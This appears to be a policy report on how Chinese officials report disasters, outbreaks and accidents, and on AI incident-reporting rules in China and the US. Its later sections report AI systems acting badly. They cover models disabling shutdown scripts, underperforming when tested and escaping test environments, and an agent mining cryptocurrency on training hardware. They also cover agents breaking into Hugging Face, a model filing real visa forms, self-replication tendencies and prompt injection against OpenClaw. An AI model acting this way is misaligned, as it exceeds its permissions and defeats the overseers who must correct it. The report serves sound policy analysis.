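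All three studies concern routine figures that officials report repeatedly against a known target. A strange illness or an overloaded chemical yard has no target and no earlier figure to compare it with, so officials who would report 1,003 deaths as 1,000 might still report a new virus.

### Bird flu in 2013

Chinese authorities did report an outbreak in 2013. The first known patient with H7N9, a strain of bird flu not previously found in people, fell ill in Shanghai on 19 February. China CDC identified the virus on 29 March. Two days later the government announced three cases, told the WHO and released the genome. Within two weeks of the announcement, Rongbao Gao and colleagues had described the three patients, all of whom died, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 2020, nine days passed between the first complete sequencing of the COVID-19 virus and the publication of its genome.

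According to *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology*, most H7N9 cases that spring were reported to the authorities as "pneumonia of unknown etiology". Wuhan's hospitals later avoided this channel. It worked for H7N9 even though, according to the same study, hospitals had used the category little and unevenly before then.

Several things made honesty easier in 2013. The virus was a type of influenza, which China's laboratories already tested for. It rarely passed between people, so an announcement could frighten the public but was unlikely to force the government to close a city. The national legislature's annual session had also ended on 17 March, twelve days before China CDC identified the virus, so officials could warn the public without disrupting the session.

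China CDC also held the finding from the time the virus was identified. In Wuhan, the first results went to hospitals and commercial laboratories, and local officials had weeks to decide what the results meant.

Reporting H7N9 still caused heavy losses when Shanghai closed its live poultry markets on 6 April. But these fell mainly on farmers and traders, and few officials had reason to fear that the virus would expose their own misconduct.

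The handling of H7N9 is famous for having gone well, so it is as selective an example as the three disasters. It does show that Chinese officials don't always hide outbreaks. It also supports a narrower explanation of Wuhan, that the same reporting system succeeds or fails depending on how much the news threatens the people who must pass it on.

### The death count after restrictions ended in December 2022

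China lifted most of its COVID-19 restrictions on 7 December 2022, and the virus spread through most of the population within weeks. On 20 December health officials said they would count a death only if the virus had caused it through respiratory failure. This excluded, for example, an infected patient who died of a heart attack. Reported deaths stayed at a few a day while crematoriums in Beijing struggled to keep up.

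| Source | Period | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Health Commission, 14 January 2023 | 8 December to 12 January | 59,938 | Deaths in hospital, 5,503 of them from respiratory failure |
| China CDC, February 2023 | 8 December to 9 February | 83,150 | Deaths in hospital |
| Xiao and colleagues, August 2023 | December and January | 1.87 million (range 0.71 to 4.43 million) | All deaths above the normal number, among people aged 30 and over |

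The last estimate comes from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*, by Hong Xiao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*. They counted obituaries at three Chinese universities and used internet searches for death-related terms to extend the result to the rest of the country. The range is very wide partly because university staff are not typical of China's population. Even the low end of the range is more than eight times the official figure.

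Cremations in Zhejiang province provide a cruder check. The provincial government recorded about 171,000 in the first three months of 2023, compared with 99,000 a year earlier. The extra 72,000 came close to the official hospital toll for the entire country. Zhejiang has about 4.7% of China's people, so a similar increase everywhere would mean roughly 1.5 million extra deaths. The Financial Times reported in July 2023 that the province had removed the figures from its website.

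Much of the gap between the official toll and these estimates can be explained without concealment in the strict sense. The government openly announced its narrow definition, and from January 2023 it labelled its totals as hospital deaths. Many elderly people died at home, and overwhelmed hospitals could not test everyone. But officials chose a rule bound to produce a low number, as Wuhan's health commission had done in January 2020 when it counted only patients linked to the market. Michael Ryan of the WHO said in early January 2023 that the government's definition was too narrow.

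The removal of Zhejiang's figures is harder to excuse, and so is the reporting of infections. Bloomberg reported on 23 December that, according to minutes of an internal National Health Commission meeting, officials estimated that 248 million people had caught the virus in the first 20 days of the month, nearly 37 million of them on a single day. The published count for that day was about 3,000. On 25 December, the commission stopped publishing daily figures.

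In the winter of 2022–23, the central government had its own estimate of a huge epidemic but published a number thousands of times smaller. Local officials were not hiding the epidemic from Beijing by then. This is evidence against the idea that the central government had learned from Wuhan to tell the public more, though it shows little about whether local officials had learned to report upward.

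### Altered blood tests in Tianshui

Local officials in Tianshui, a city in the north-western province of Gansu, faced a test of that kind in July 2025. Cooks at a private kindergarten had been colouring food with industrial pigment to make it look attractive in pictures for parents. The yellow pigment was about 21% lead by weight, and the packets were marked inedible. Of the 251 children, 247 had too much lead in their blood. Chongqing Daily (2025) printed the full report by Gansu's provincial investigators.

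Tianshui's Second People's Hospital could have raised the alarm months earlier. Between May 2024 and June 2025 it found high lead levels in seven children from the kindergarten, with readings from 153 to 440 micrograms per litre. One child first tested high in November 2024, then five more times over the next six months. The investigators found that nobody at the hospital connected the cases or alerted the kindergarten.

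Staff also lowered two of the seven results, one from 292.37 to 42.37 and the other from 440.14 to 103. Chinese guidelines treat 100 as the level at which lead becomes a concern, so one child now appeared healthy and the other only just above the limit.

It is unclear whom this was meant to protect. The hospital sent out the other five high readings unchanged, so it was probably not trying to hide the whole cluster. The investigators found that staff altered the numbers when they should have repeated the tests. A technician might have assumed that 440 was a machine error and changed it out of laziness. The result would still have been deliberately false, and the child's parents would still have had no warning. The laboratory had illegally changed blood-lead results before.

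Gansu's disease control centre made a different error. On 2 and 3 July it tested 267 blood samples from the kindergarten after leaving them to stand for two hours and 40 minutes. The blood had separated, and staff tested only the clear plasma at the top. Nearly all the lead in blood is in the red cells, so the results were far too low.

Dang reported in the South China Morning Post that both the disease control agency and the hospital had falsified results. The official findings on the agency are less severe. Investigators blamed its false readings on careless work and poor quality control, but they also found that it later evaded responsibility and obstructed the inquiry. The agency seems to have made a mistake and then concealed it when the mistake threatened the agency's leaders.

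Some of the regulators' conduct resembles what happened in Tianjin. The district education bureau ignored that the kindergarten was recruiting pupils without a licence. A local market inspector accepted meals and shopping cards from the kindergarten's investor, and the quarterly food safety checks were a formality.

Families in the kindergarten lead poisoning case met a "web of denials", unconvincing explanations and badly conducted tests, according to China Digital Times, a website that follows Chinese censorship and online debate. In early July, city authorities announced that 233 children were affected and eight people were in detention. In *Local government investigation into kindergarten lead poisoning in China reveals deep distrust*, McCarthy reported for CNN that many people did not believe the city's findings.

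On 12 July the province took over the case and put its party secretary and governor in charge. Caixin's *China Province Elevates Probe Into Kindergarten Lead-Poisoning Scandal* (2025) called this an unusually high-level response to a local food-safety incident, amid rising public anger. The provincial team published its report eight days later. By then, retests had added 14 children to the city's count. The party's disciplinary body was investigating 17 people from the hospital, the disease control centre and the local regulators, and had opened cases against ten more senior officials, including Tianshui's party secretary and the head of the provincial health commission.

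The behaviour of the hospital and the disease control centre shows no clear improvement, but the correction was fast and detailed. The investigators published the original and altered readings side by side and blamed an agency of the province they worked for. Zhengzhou's residents waited six months to learn that officials had hidden deaths, although a flood across a province takes longer to investigate than a case at one kindergarten. In Tianshui, the higher authorities acted after the public had rejected the first official answer, so a similar error might have gone uncorrected if it had affected fewer families or drawn less public attention.

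### Hidden deaths and hidden tunnels in China's mines

Mining companies have strong reasons to hide deaths, and they often operate in remote places where few outsiders would notice. Several cases came to light in 2023. In Hebei province, authorities investigated a county's mayor and party secretary for hiding the number of deaths in a mining accident the previous September. In Liaoning, the public learned of a mine disaster only days later, when a local safety committee said it had discovered the casualties. Investigators detained or questioned officials, including a deputy mayor of Fuxin, over a suspected cover-up, according to the South China Morning Post's *China pledges ‘crackdown on cover-ups’ after recent deadly mining disaster*.

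The longest-running concealment was at Jingchen Mining, an iron producer in Shanxi province. Journalists reported that the company had hidden the deaths of 17 workers over 15 years. A month later, government investigators put the number at 43, according to Sixth Tone's *Mining Company in Shanxi Concealed 43 Deaths, Says Probe Report*. They also began investigating 16 officials for corruption. A company that hides one or two deaths at a time can apparently do so for many years, as the low fines for small accidents would suggest. Without the journalists' report, the investigators might not have looked for the other deaths.

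The two mining stories of October 2026 show that such conduct continues and that courts punish some of it. China Daily's *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents* (2026) reports prison and other sentences for 41 people over deaths at iron mines in Shanxi, for crimes that included bribery and failing to report accidents. A week later, China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) described a smaller deception, a false report rather than a concealed accident. Falsifying the time can still help an official, because a later starting time can make a late report look punctual.

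A gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi on 22 May 2026 killed at least 82 people, the worst toll in a Chinese mine since 2009. The company had hidden the danger rather than the deaths. Chen and Woo reported for Reuters that within four days investigators had found tunnels left off the mine's maps, fake doors and missing trackers, the devices that show where miners are. Without trackers, rescuers would also have struggled to tell who was underground. Early reports put the number of missing at nine, and by 26 May it was two.

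Central officials were open about the explosion. A senior official called for rescuers to verify the number of missing and for the authorities to release accurate information promptly, according to China's State Council, and state media published the early findings about the hidden tunnels. This kind of disclosure does Beijing the least damage, because the accusations were against a mining company. As in Tianjin, the truth about the site came out only after the explosion. The first findings did not establish whether regulators had missed the hidden tunnels or known about them.

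Better instruments will not necessarily close this gap. Modern mines have sensors that continuously measure methane and carbon monoxide, but a mining expert named Tong told China Daily (2026) that workers may cover or interfere with them when frequent alarms could stop production. Another expert, Ding, said "the scariest part is when problems cannot be discovered" and considered falsification more dangerous than the faults it hides.

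These cases cannot show whether concealment in mines is becoming more or less common. A rise in prosecutions might mean that companies are hiding more deaths or that investigators are finding more of the hidden ones. The pollution studies avoid this problem by comparing official readings with independent satellite measurements, but there is no equivalent check on mine deaths.

### New rules since 2021

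China has rewritten much of the law on reporting since the Zhengzhou floods. The Emergency Response Law of 2024 and the revised infectious disease law, which took effect in September 2025, both ban concealing, delaying or interfering with reports. A law on public health emergencies followed in November 2025. While drafting the two health laws, legislators discussed protecting people from liability for lawful reports. The disease law also lets the government use its strictest control measures against a serious outbreak before the cause is known, so officials no longer need to wait for a diagnosis, as they did in Wuhan.

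The new rules also give the authorities more ways to learn of an outbreak. Yang describes measures issued in December 2025 that require hospitals to report unusual numbers of patients at fever clinics and add sources of information such as online drug sales and calls from the public. A February 2026 rule offers rewards to the first people to report a major outbreak. If these sources had existed in December 2019, Wuhan's officials would have found it harder to keep news of the outbreak within the province by handling case reports through phone calls and emailed lists.

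For natural disasters, the State Council's provisional measures of August 2025 remove some of the uncertainty that Zhengzhou's officials could exploit. The central government must now investigate any flash flood or landslide that leaves 30 or more people dead or missing, and the province must investigate those that leave 10 to 29. Investigators have the same deadlines as in accident inquiries and must publish their findings unless the law requires secrecy. Anyone they question must tell the truth and hand over records.

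A fixed threshold could create the problem that Fisman and Wang found with death ceilings, because a county with 31 dead has a reason to report 29. As a partial remedy, the measures allow central investigators to take over a case, with the State Council's approval, if the public doubts the official death toll in a serious disaster. Bereaved families who publish their own lists of names could therefore bring about the inquiry that a low count was meant to avoid. But censors can keep such doubts from spreading, and each investigation team still includes officials from the affected area's government.

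Yang gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether China would handle the next new disease better than it handled COVID-19. He thinks abnormal signals are now less likely to stay within one hospital or city, and that China should perform well in the middle and later stages of an outbreak. He is much less confident about the first uncertain days, when officials who pass on bad news still risk their careers and disease control agencies still answer to party leaders. He thinks the new laws against concealment cannot remove the reasons for it.

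The Tianshui and mining cases support Yang's caution, although neither directly tests the new health laws. The Tianshui poisoning came to light in July 2025, before those laws took effect, and separate rules govern mining accidents. But the disease control centre in Gansu obstructed an inquiry eight months after the revised Emergency Response Law took effect. Yang also points out that China looked well prepared before COVID-19. In July 2019, five months before the first patients in Wuhan, the National Health Commission held a national exercise simulating an imported outbreak of a new coronavirus. Officials practised reporting the outbreak, investigating it and explaining it to the public, but they risked nothing by reporting simulated cases.

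## What Chinese AI firms and officials must report, and what they have disclosed

Chinese AI firms have no named category for reporting a model that does something alarming in a test, unlike hospitals, which have one for unexplained pneumonia (though doctors seldom use it). The reporting rules that cover AI come mostly from cybersecurity and online content control, and nearly all of them apply only after something has gone wrong.

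Frontier AI developers, which train general-purpose models near the most capable of their time, have the most to report. In China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and the technology groups Alibaba and ByteDance.

### Four hours to report an incident

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, sets the strictest reporting deadlines in its measures on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The measures cover anyone who owns or runs a network in China or provides services over one, including any firm with an online chatbot. Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* (2025), a law firm's guide, gives the main thresholds.

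| Grade | Effect on systems | People whose data leaked | Economic loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly serious | Large-scale paralysis and complete loss of business capacity | 100 million or more | 100 million or more |
| Serious | Long interruption or partial paralysis | 10 million or more | 20 million or more |
| Major | Interruption that noticeably reduces efficiency | 1 million or more | 5 million or more |
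| General | Lesser effects | Under 1 million | Under 5 million |

Firms must report incidents graded "major" or above. Most have four hours from discovering the incident to tell their province's cyberspace administration. If the incident is graded "serious" or above, the provincial office has another hour to tell the CAC in Beijing, which should therefore know within five hours of the discovery. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the agency that protects their sector, which must pass on serious cases within 30 minutes. Bird & Bird list no deadline for a province to pass on an incident graded only "major", so the CAC might not hear about a leak affecting five million people for some time.

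The first report must cover what happened, when and where, the harm so far and the steps taken. An analysis of the causes can follow. The firm must send the regulator a full review within 30 days of resolving the incident. Inside Privacy (2025), a law firm's blog, also lists a fuller report due within 72 hours, which Bird & Bird do not mention. The maximum fines are 10 million yuan for a firm and 1 million yuan for an individual.

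The measures punish late, omitted, false and concealed reports, much as the accident rules do. A firm that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none, which gives firms a reason to report honestly without weakening the penalties for concealment. But this leniency applies only to firms, so it doesn't help a provincial official who worries about how an incident at a prized local company will look in Beijing.

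A second text, a set of emergency guidelines for generative AI services, deals with AI directly. TC260, the committee that drafts most of China's AI safety standards, issued the guidelines in September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, they cover three types of incident: harmful or illegal content (including a model teaching users hacking techniques), leaked or corrupted data, and attacks on the model itself. Firms grade each incident on a four-level scale based on the importance of the service, the business losses and the harm to society. The newsletter's example of the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

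The guidelines ask firms to monitor a model's inputs and outputs in real time and to notify regulators of significant incidents. They place notification in the response stage, after a firm has classified an event as an incident, rather than in the earlier monitoring and warning stage. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of human control.

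### A worrying test result with no harm yet

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a cyberattack or escaping human control. A bad result is a warning sign, like the chemical stocks in Tianjin or the rainfall forecasts in Zhengzhou. Suppose a Chinese developer finds, in a sealed test, that its next model could help an amateur attack a power grid. The test has interrupted no service, leaked no data and cost nobody any money, so it meets none of the numerical thresholds in the CAC's measures. Each grade of incident also covers other threats to national security or social stability, but a firm could reasonably argue that a test result is not an incident.

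The position of a developer under the present rules is roughly as follows.

| What the developer discovers | Duty to report it |
|---|---|
| A failure of its service costs 5 million yuan or exposes a million people's data | Yes, within four hours for most firms |
| Its agent breaks into a computer abroad and does little damage | Probably none, because the loss is too small and the breach happened outside China |
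| A sealed test shows that its model could aid a serious cyberattack | No specific duty |
| Its software product has a security flaw that nobody has exploited | Yes, to the industry ministry within two days |

The second row is open to interpretation. Inside Privacy reads the measures as covering only incidents within China's borders, but the CAC could interpret them more broadly.

Other rules come close to covering the third row. Since August 2023, firms offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to register it and pass a security assessment first. But the 31 risks in the matching national standard concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the present rules mainly target such harms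 and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. A regulator could therefore read a complete assessment and learn little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. The rules also concern services, and Chinese legal scholars and industry figures noted in *Science* that they exempt research and the open release of models, according to AI Safety in China. A model still in training may therefore fall outside them entirely.

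A lawyer could argue that the Emergency Response Law's general duty to report abnormal conditions covers a frightening AI test result, since the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area to monitor. But the law was written for hazards like gas leaks and sick poultry, and it would be a weak basis for punishing a developer who did not report such a result. The AI article that legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 creates no new obligations for developers.

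The fourth row shows that Chinese regulators can require companies to report a danger before it causes harm. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. A trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards might count as such a flaw, but a model's skill at hacking probably doesn't, because the model is working as designed.

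Zhang and colleagues want regulators to close the gap by requiring tests for catastrophic risks and "frontier safety policies", in which a developer announces in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what precautions it would then take. Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a voluntary model for such policies in July 2025, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. These policies help reporting because developers must decide what counts as bad news before there is any, whereas officials in Wuhan chose the definition of a case when patients were already in hospital.

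Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model AI law that would go further, requiring developers to monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a system's life. According to AI Safety in China, it is unclear whether or when China will pass a general AI law.

### What Framework 3.0 changed

TC260 published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Earlier versions mentioned loss of human control, but the new one is far more specific about how models misbehave. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described version 2.0 as a non-binding document that might preview later standards or regulations.

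TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) adds to its list of risks models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. An accompanying box describes industry reports of models that altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface says that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement and calls for vigilance about whether this will outrun human control.

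People rarely report what they have not been told to look for. A junior safety engineer in Beijing can now cite an official document that recognises the danger of a model hiding its abilities.

The framework does not create a legal duty to report. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that it is guidance, although regulators can use it as a "ruler" to measure firms against. Firms that comply may also gain customers' trust. Neither gives a developer a strong reason to report a bad test result, because regulators cannot assess a result they do not know about and customers are unlikely to reward a firm for announcing one.

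CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes the more promising change, a three-layer system of checks. Firms assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review some of the results and carry out spot checks. If Beijing made this compulsory and included dangerous capabilities, officials could learn of a problem without relying on the developer to volunteer it. Much would depend on who chose and paid the third parties, as the case of Ruihai's safety assessors showed in Tianjin. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that compliance testing is still incomplete and said that regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and the strength of safeguards were urgently needed.

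### What Chinese developers publish about dangerous capabilities

A survey of 13 leading Chinese developers found that only three had published evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The survey predates the 2026 disclosures, so the number may now be higher, but those disclosures have mostly described precautions rather than the test results behind them.

A firm may publish nothing because it ran no tests or because it showed the results only to officials, so a lack of published results does not prove concealment. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference in July, found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If regulators ask mainly about forbidden content, such a lab will test mainly for that. Several people who spoke to Asia Society also argued that US limits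 on computing power leave Chinese labs with less of it for testing. This is plausible for large experiments, but writing up a completed test takes very few resources.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer that seems to have withheld safety test results. It reportedly evaluated its models for frontier risks, including the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish its findings, according to Zhang and colleagues. In September 2025 it did publish safety tests of its R1 model alongside an article in *Nature*, comparing how often R1 and rival models gave harmful answers. The unpublished tests concerned what a model might do, not just what it would say to a user, and poor results would have been much more awkward for a company whose models anyone can download.

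DeepSeek may have shared the unpublished results with the government. If so, upward reporting worked and only public release failed, as happened with the virus genome in January 2020. No Chinese rule would have required DeepSeek to report the results to the government or publish them.

In 2026 the leading firms became more willing to discuss safety. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, both spoke publicly about safety evaluation and responsible deployment, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing. In October, AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task. It also covered Moonshot's steps to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. Disclosing a remedy is useful because it admits to a problem, but outsiders still need the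 test results to judge how bad the problem was and whether the remedy worked.

Zhipu disclosed the most. In August 2026 it opened a website listing security flaws that its GLM models had found in other people's software. The site listed more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu presented its new model, GLM-5.3, as a benefit to defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu also delayed releasing the model's weights, the numbers people need to run it on their own computers, because of the cybersecurity risk.

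Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights is better evidence of caution than its website listing software flaws. The list protects people who use the software, but it also advertises how capable the model is, so Zhipu had a commercial reason to publish it. Holding back the weights put Zhipu at a disadvantage, since Chinese developers compete for users by making their models free to download. Neither step shows whether Zhipu would disclose something with no commercial appeal, such as a model that deceived its testers.

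Chinese institutes outside these companies have published more alarming findings. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 models situations in which copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in workload or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia AI, which runs a public risk monitor, announced in August 2026 that its risk measures had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, according to a headline in AI Safety in China. So researchers in China can publish bad news about AI models in general, at least when it embarrasses no single company.

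The state's own tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has disclosed less. In April 2024 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, launched a safety benchmark that included tests for power-seeking and hostility to humanity. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the results published a year later covered only hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. But in November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team, and rated two of them high risk.

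CAICT expanded the benchmark in February 2026 to include deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. AI Safety in China reports that the first results of 2026 concerned agents that run on phones and other devices, and that many of these agents struggled to refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models. Anonymous results can warn regulators and developers without causing disputes between companies, but they are of little use to a hospital or bank deciding which model to buy.

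### Log4j: a warning that reached the ministry too late

In 2021 Alibaba Cloud faced consequences for reporting a software flaw to the engineers who could fix it but not to the Chinese government. The flaw was in Log4j, a free program for recording what software does, which companies around the world have built into their products. Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, maintain Log4j. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told Apache that the flaw could let an attacker take over computers running the program.

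Apache's volunteers began working on a fix. On 8 December Chen wrote again and urged them to hurry, because people in Chinese security chat groups were already discussing the details. The flaw became public the next day, and attackers started to use it while companies rushed to install the fix.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said it had learned of the flaw on 9 December, 15 days after Apache, and from a cybersecurity organisation rather than from Alibaba Cloud. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended the company for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about vulnerabilities. The ministry complained that Alibaba Cloud had not reported the flaw promptly or supported its work effectively. The company replied that its engineer had followed normal industry practice by writing to the maintainers, and that it had not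 realised at first how serious the flaw was.

The rule requiring product makers to report flaws within two days was then less than three months old. Apache made Log4j, but Alibaba Cloud used it in its own products, so the ministry had grounds to expect a report. The rule also requires firms to notify the maker of a faulty component immediately. Chen had done this by notifying Apache, and of the two required reports, this was the one that could get the flaw repaired.

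The Log4j case is the clearest evidence that Chinese regulators want early technical warnings and expect firms to supply them. The ministry objected to being left out, not to the firm's message to Apache. A government that wanted to avoid bad news would not have complained about receiving it late. The common account of a firm punished for warning the world is also overstated because the penalty, a six-month suspension from an information-sharing scheme, was mild for one of China's largest technology companies.

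It also taught firms that the ministry wants to be told early, even about problems it can't fix itself. In 2022 Microsoft linked the reporting rule to Chinese state hackers' increased use of unknown software flaws. If Microsoft was right, hackers exploit some of the flaws reported to Beijing before they are fixed, and foreign developers have reason to be wary of any Chinese system that collects reports of dangerous AI capabilities.

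### ROME: an agent that mined cryptocurrency

At the end of 2025, another team linked to Alibaba made a disclosure that no regulator had asked for. It appeared in *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper by Weixun Wang and colleagues on how they built ROME, an AI agent that writes software and carries out tasks on a computer. They trained ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that earns good scores.

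During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised alarms about traffic from the team's servers. The researchers first assumed that they had set up their network badly or that an intruder had got in. But the alarms kept returning at irregular times, in different training runs. The team compared the times of the alarms with its records of the agent's activity and found that the agent had caused them. It had opened a connection to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks called for neither.

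Wang and colleagues treated this as a safety problem, not just a fault in their network settings. They wrote that current models remain markedly underdeveloped in safety and controllability, and they created extra training data to discourage such behaviour. The agent was probably not trying to make money. It had found actions that its training did not rule out and that nobody had thought to forbid.

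This was an incident under the definitions used here, because the agent had already breached the limits of its environment. But the reported consequences were small, and probably far below the 5 million yuan at which the CAC's measures require a report. The researchers could have left the episode out of the paper and almost nobody would have known.

The two Alibaba disclosures carried different risks. Attackers could exploit the flaw Chen found until it was fixed, so it mattered a great deal who heard first. The ROME team described behaviour it had already contained in a system it controlled, and readers could learn from the account without gaining a means of attack. The team also had a scientific reason to be frank, because its paper was partly about how to train agents safely. It does not appear to have been penalised.

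ROME is good evidence that Chinese developers sometimes volunteer embarrassing findings, but weaker evidence that they do so promptly. Wang and colleagues gave no date for the alarms, so outsiders cannot tell how long they waited to disclose them. The account took up a small part of a paper mostly about software tools, and few people noticed it until March 2026, more than two months after publication. It is not publicly known whether anyone told a regulator.

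### The OpenClaw warnings

Chinese regulators acted quickly in early 2026, when a free AI agent called OpenClaw became very popular in China. Created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw runs on a user's own computer, where it can read files, send messages and operate other programs. Users called setting it up "raising a lobster", after its logo.

The first official warning came on 5 February, when the industry ministry's vulnerability database listed "relatively high security risks" in some versions of the agent. The ministry had earlier suspended Alibaba Cloud from the same platform. In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, warned that hidden instructions on a web page could trick the agent into leaking data, that it might misunderstand what its user wanted, and that some of its add-ons were malicious. A week later the Ministry of State Security,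 China's main intelligence agency, published a guide to "safe lobster farming", according to AI Safety in China.

These warnings reached many people. Readers forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times, and posts about the lobster guide passed a million views on one social network. Unlike Zhengzhou's residents in 2021, OpenClaw's users also learned what to do about the danger. CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide that covered everything from installing the agent to removing it.

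Beijing can therefore warn the public about an AI danger before a disaster, without waiting for complete evidence. But OpenClaw was an easy case because a foreigner had written it, anyone could inspect its code, and no Chinese official had approved it. The warnings did inconvenience Chinese cloud companies that offered to host the agent, which a state-backed industry alliance then began testing. But no agency had to admit that it had missed something or criticise a Chinese company's flagship model. The vulnerability database also did not depend on the developer to report flaws, because researchers were finding them independently.

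### What US developers disclosed in 2026, and how fast

American developers disclosed more serious incidents than Chinese developers did in 2026, partly because others could expose them. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By August METR, an independent evaluator, had published an investigation based on the agents' records. Official reporting rules played little part in making that year's incidents public. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of them only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents had breached and government evaluators.

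Those rules covered fewer incidents than they appeared to. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but California officials said the attack did not meet state law's threshold for mandatory reporting. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | One to four hours, depending on the operator |
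| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they were written for network failures and data theft. The European and American rules allow more time and explicitly cover dangerous AI. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers must therefore report warning signs, though they decide what their assessments conclude. Under the European code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, a provision that serves much the same purpose as the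 CAC's promise of leniency.

American disclosure was sometimes slow. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but the public learned of it about five months after the first applications. The dates alone don't show whether Anthropic was slow to notice the applications or slow to disclose them.

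The White House then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a way for them to do so. The next day, three federal agencies published detailed but voluntary practices. At the end of November, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

US developers publish more about what they test for than Chinese firms do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have issued safety frameworks and updated them as legal deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises these frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Outsiders can identify these weaknesses because the frameworks are public, but it is harder to criticise tests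 that a firm like DeepSeek has never published.

The longer list of American incidents does not prove that Chinese firms hide more. American labs had the most capable agents and ran many of them in demanding cybersecurity tests, so they had more incidents to disclose. More outsiders could also disclose incidents without the labs' permission. A breached company could announce the attack, and evaluators such as METR could publish what they found. Chinese developers work with fewer independent evaluators, and a Chinese company attacked by a rival's agent would have to consider how its regulator might react before going to the press. The difference in disclosure may be due as much to whether outsiders can report incidents as to how honest the firms are.

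### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would hold regular talks on "super intelligence" and open a direct line for telling each other about incidents involving it. The two governments made no commitment to slow AI development (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*), and China's foreign ministry had just dismissed American calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but their officials had already met to discuss AI in May 2024.

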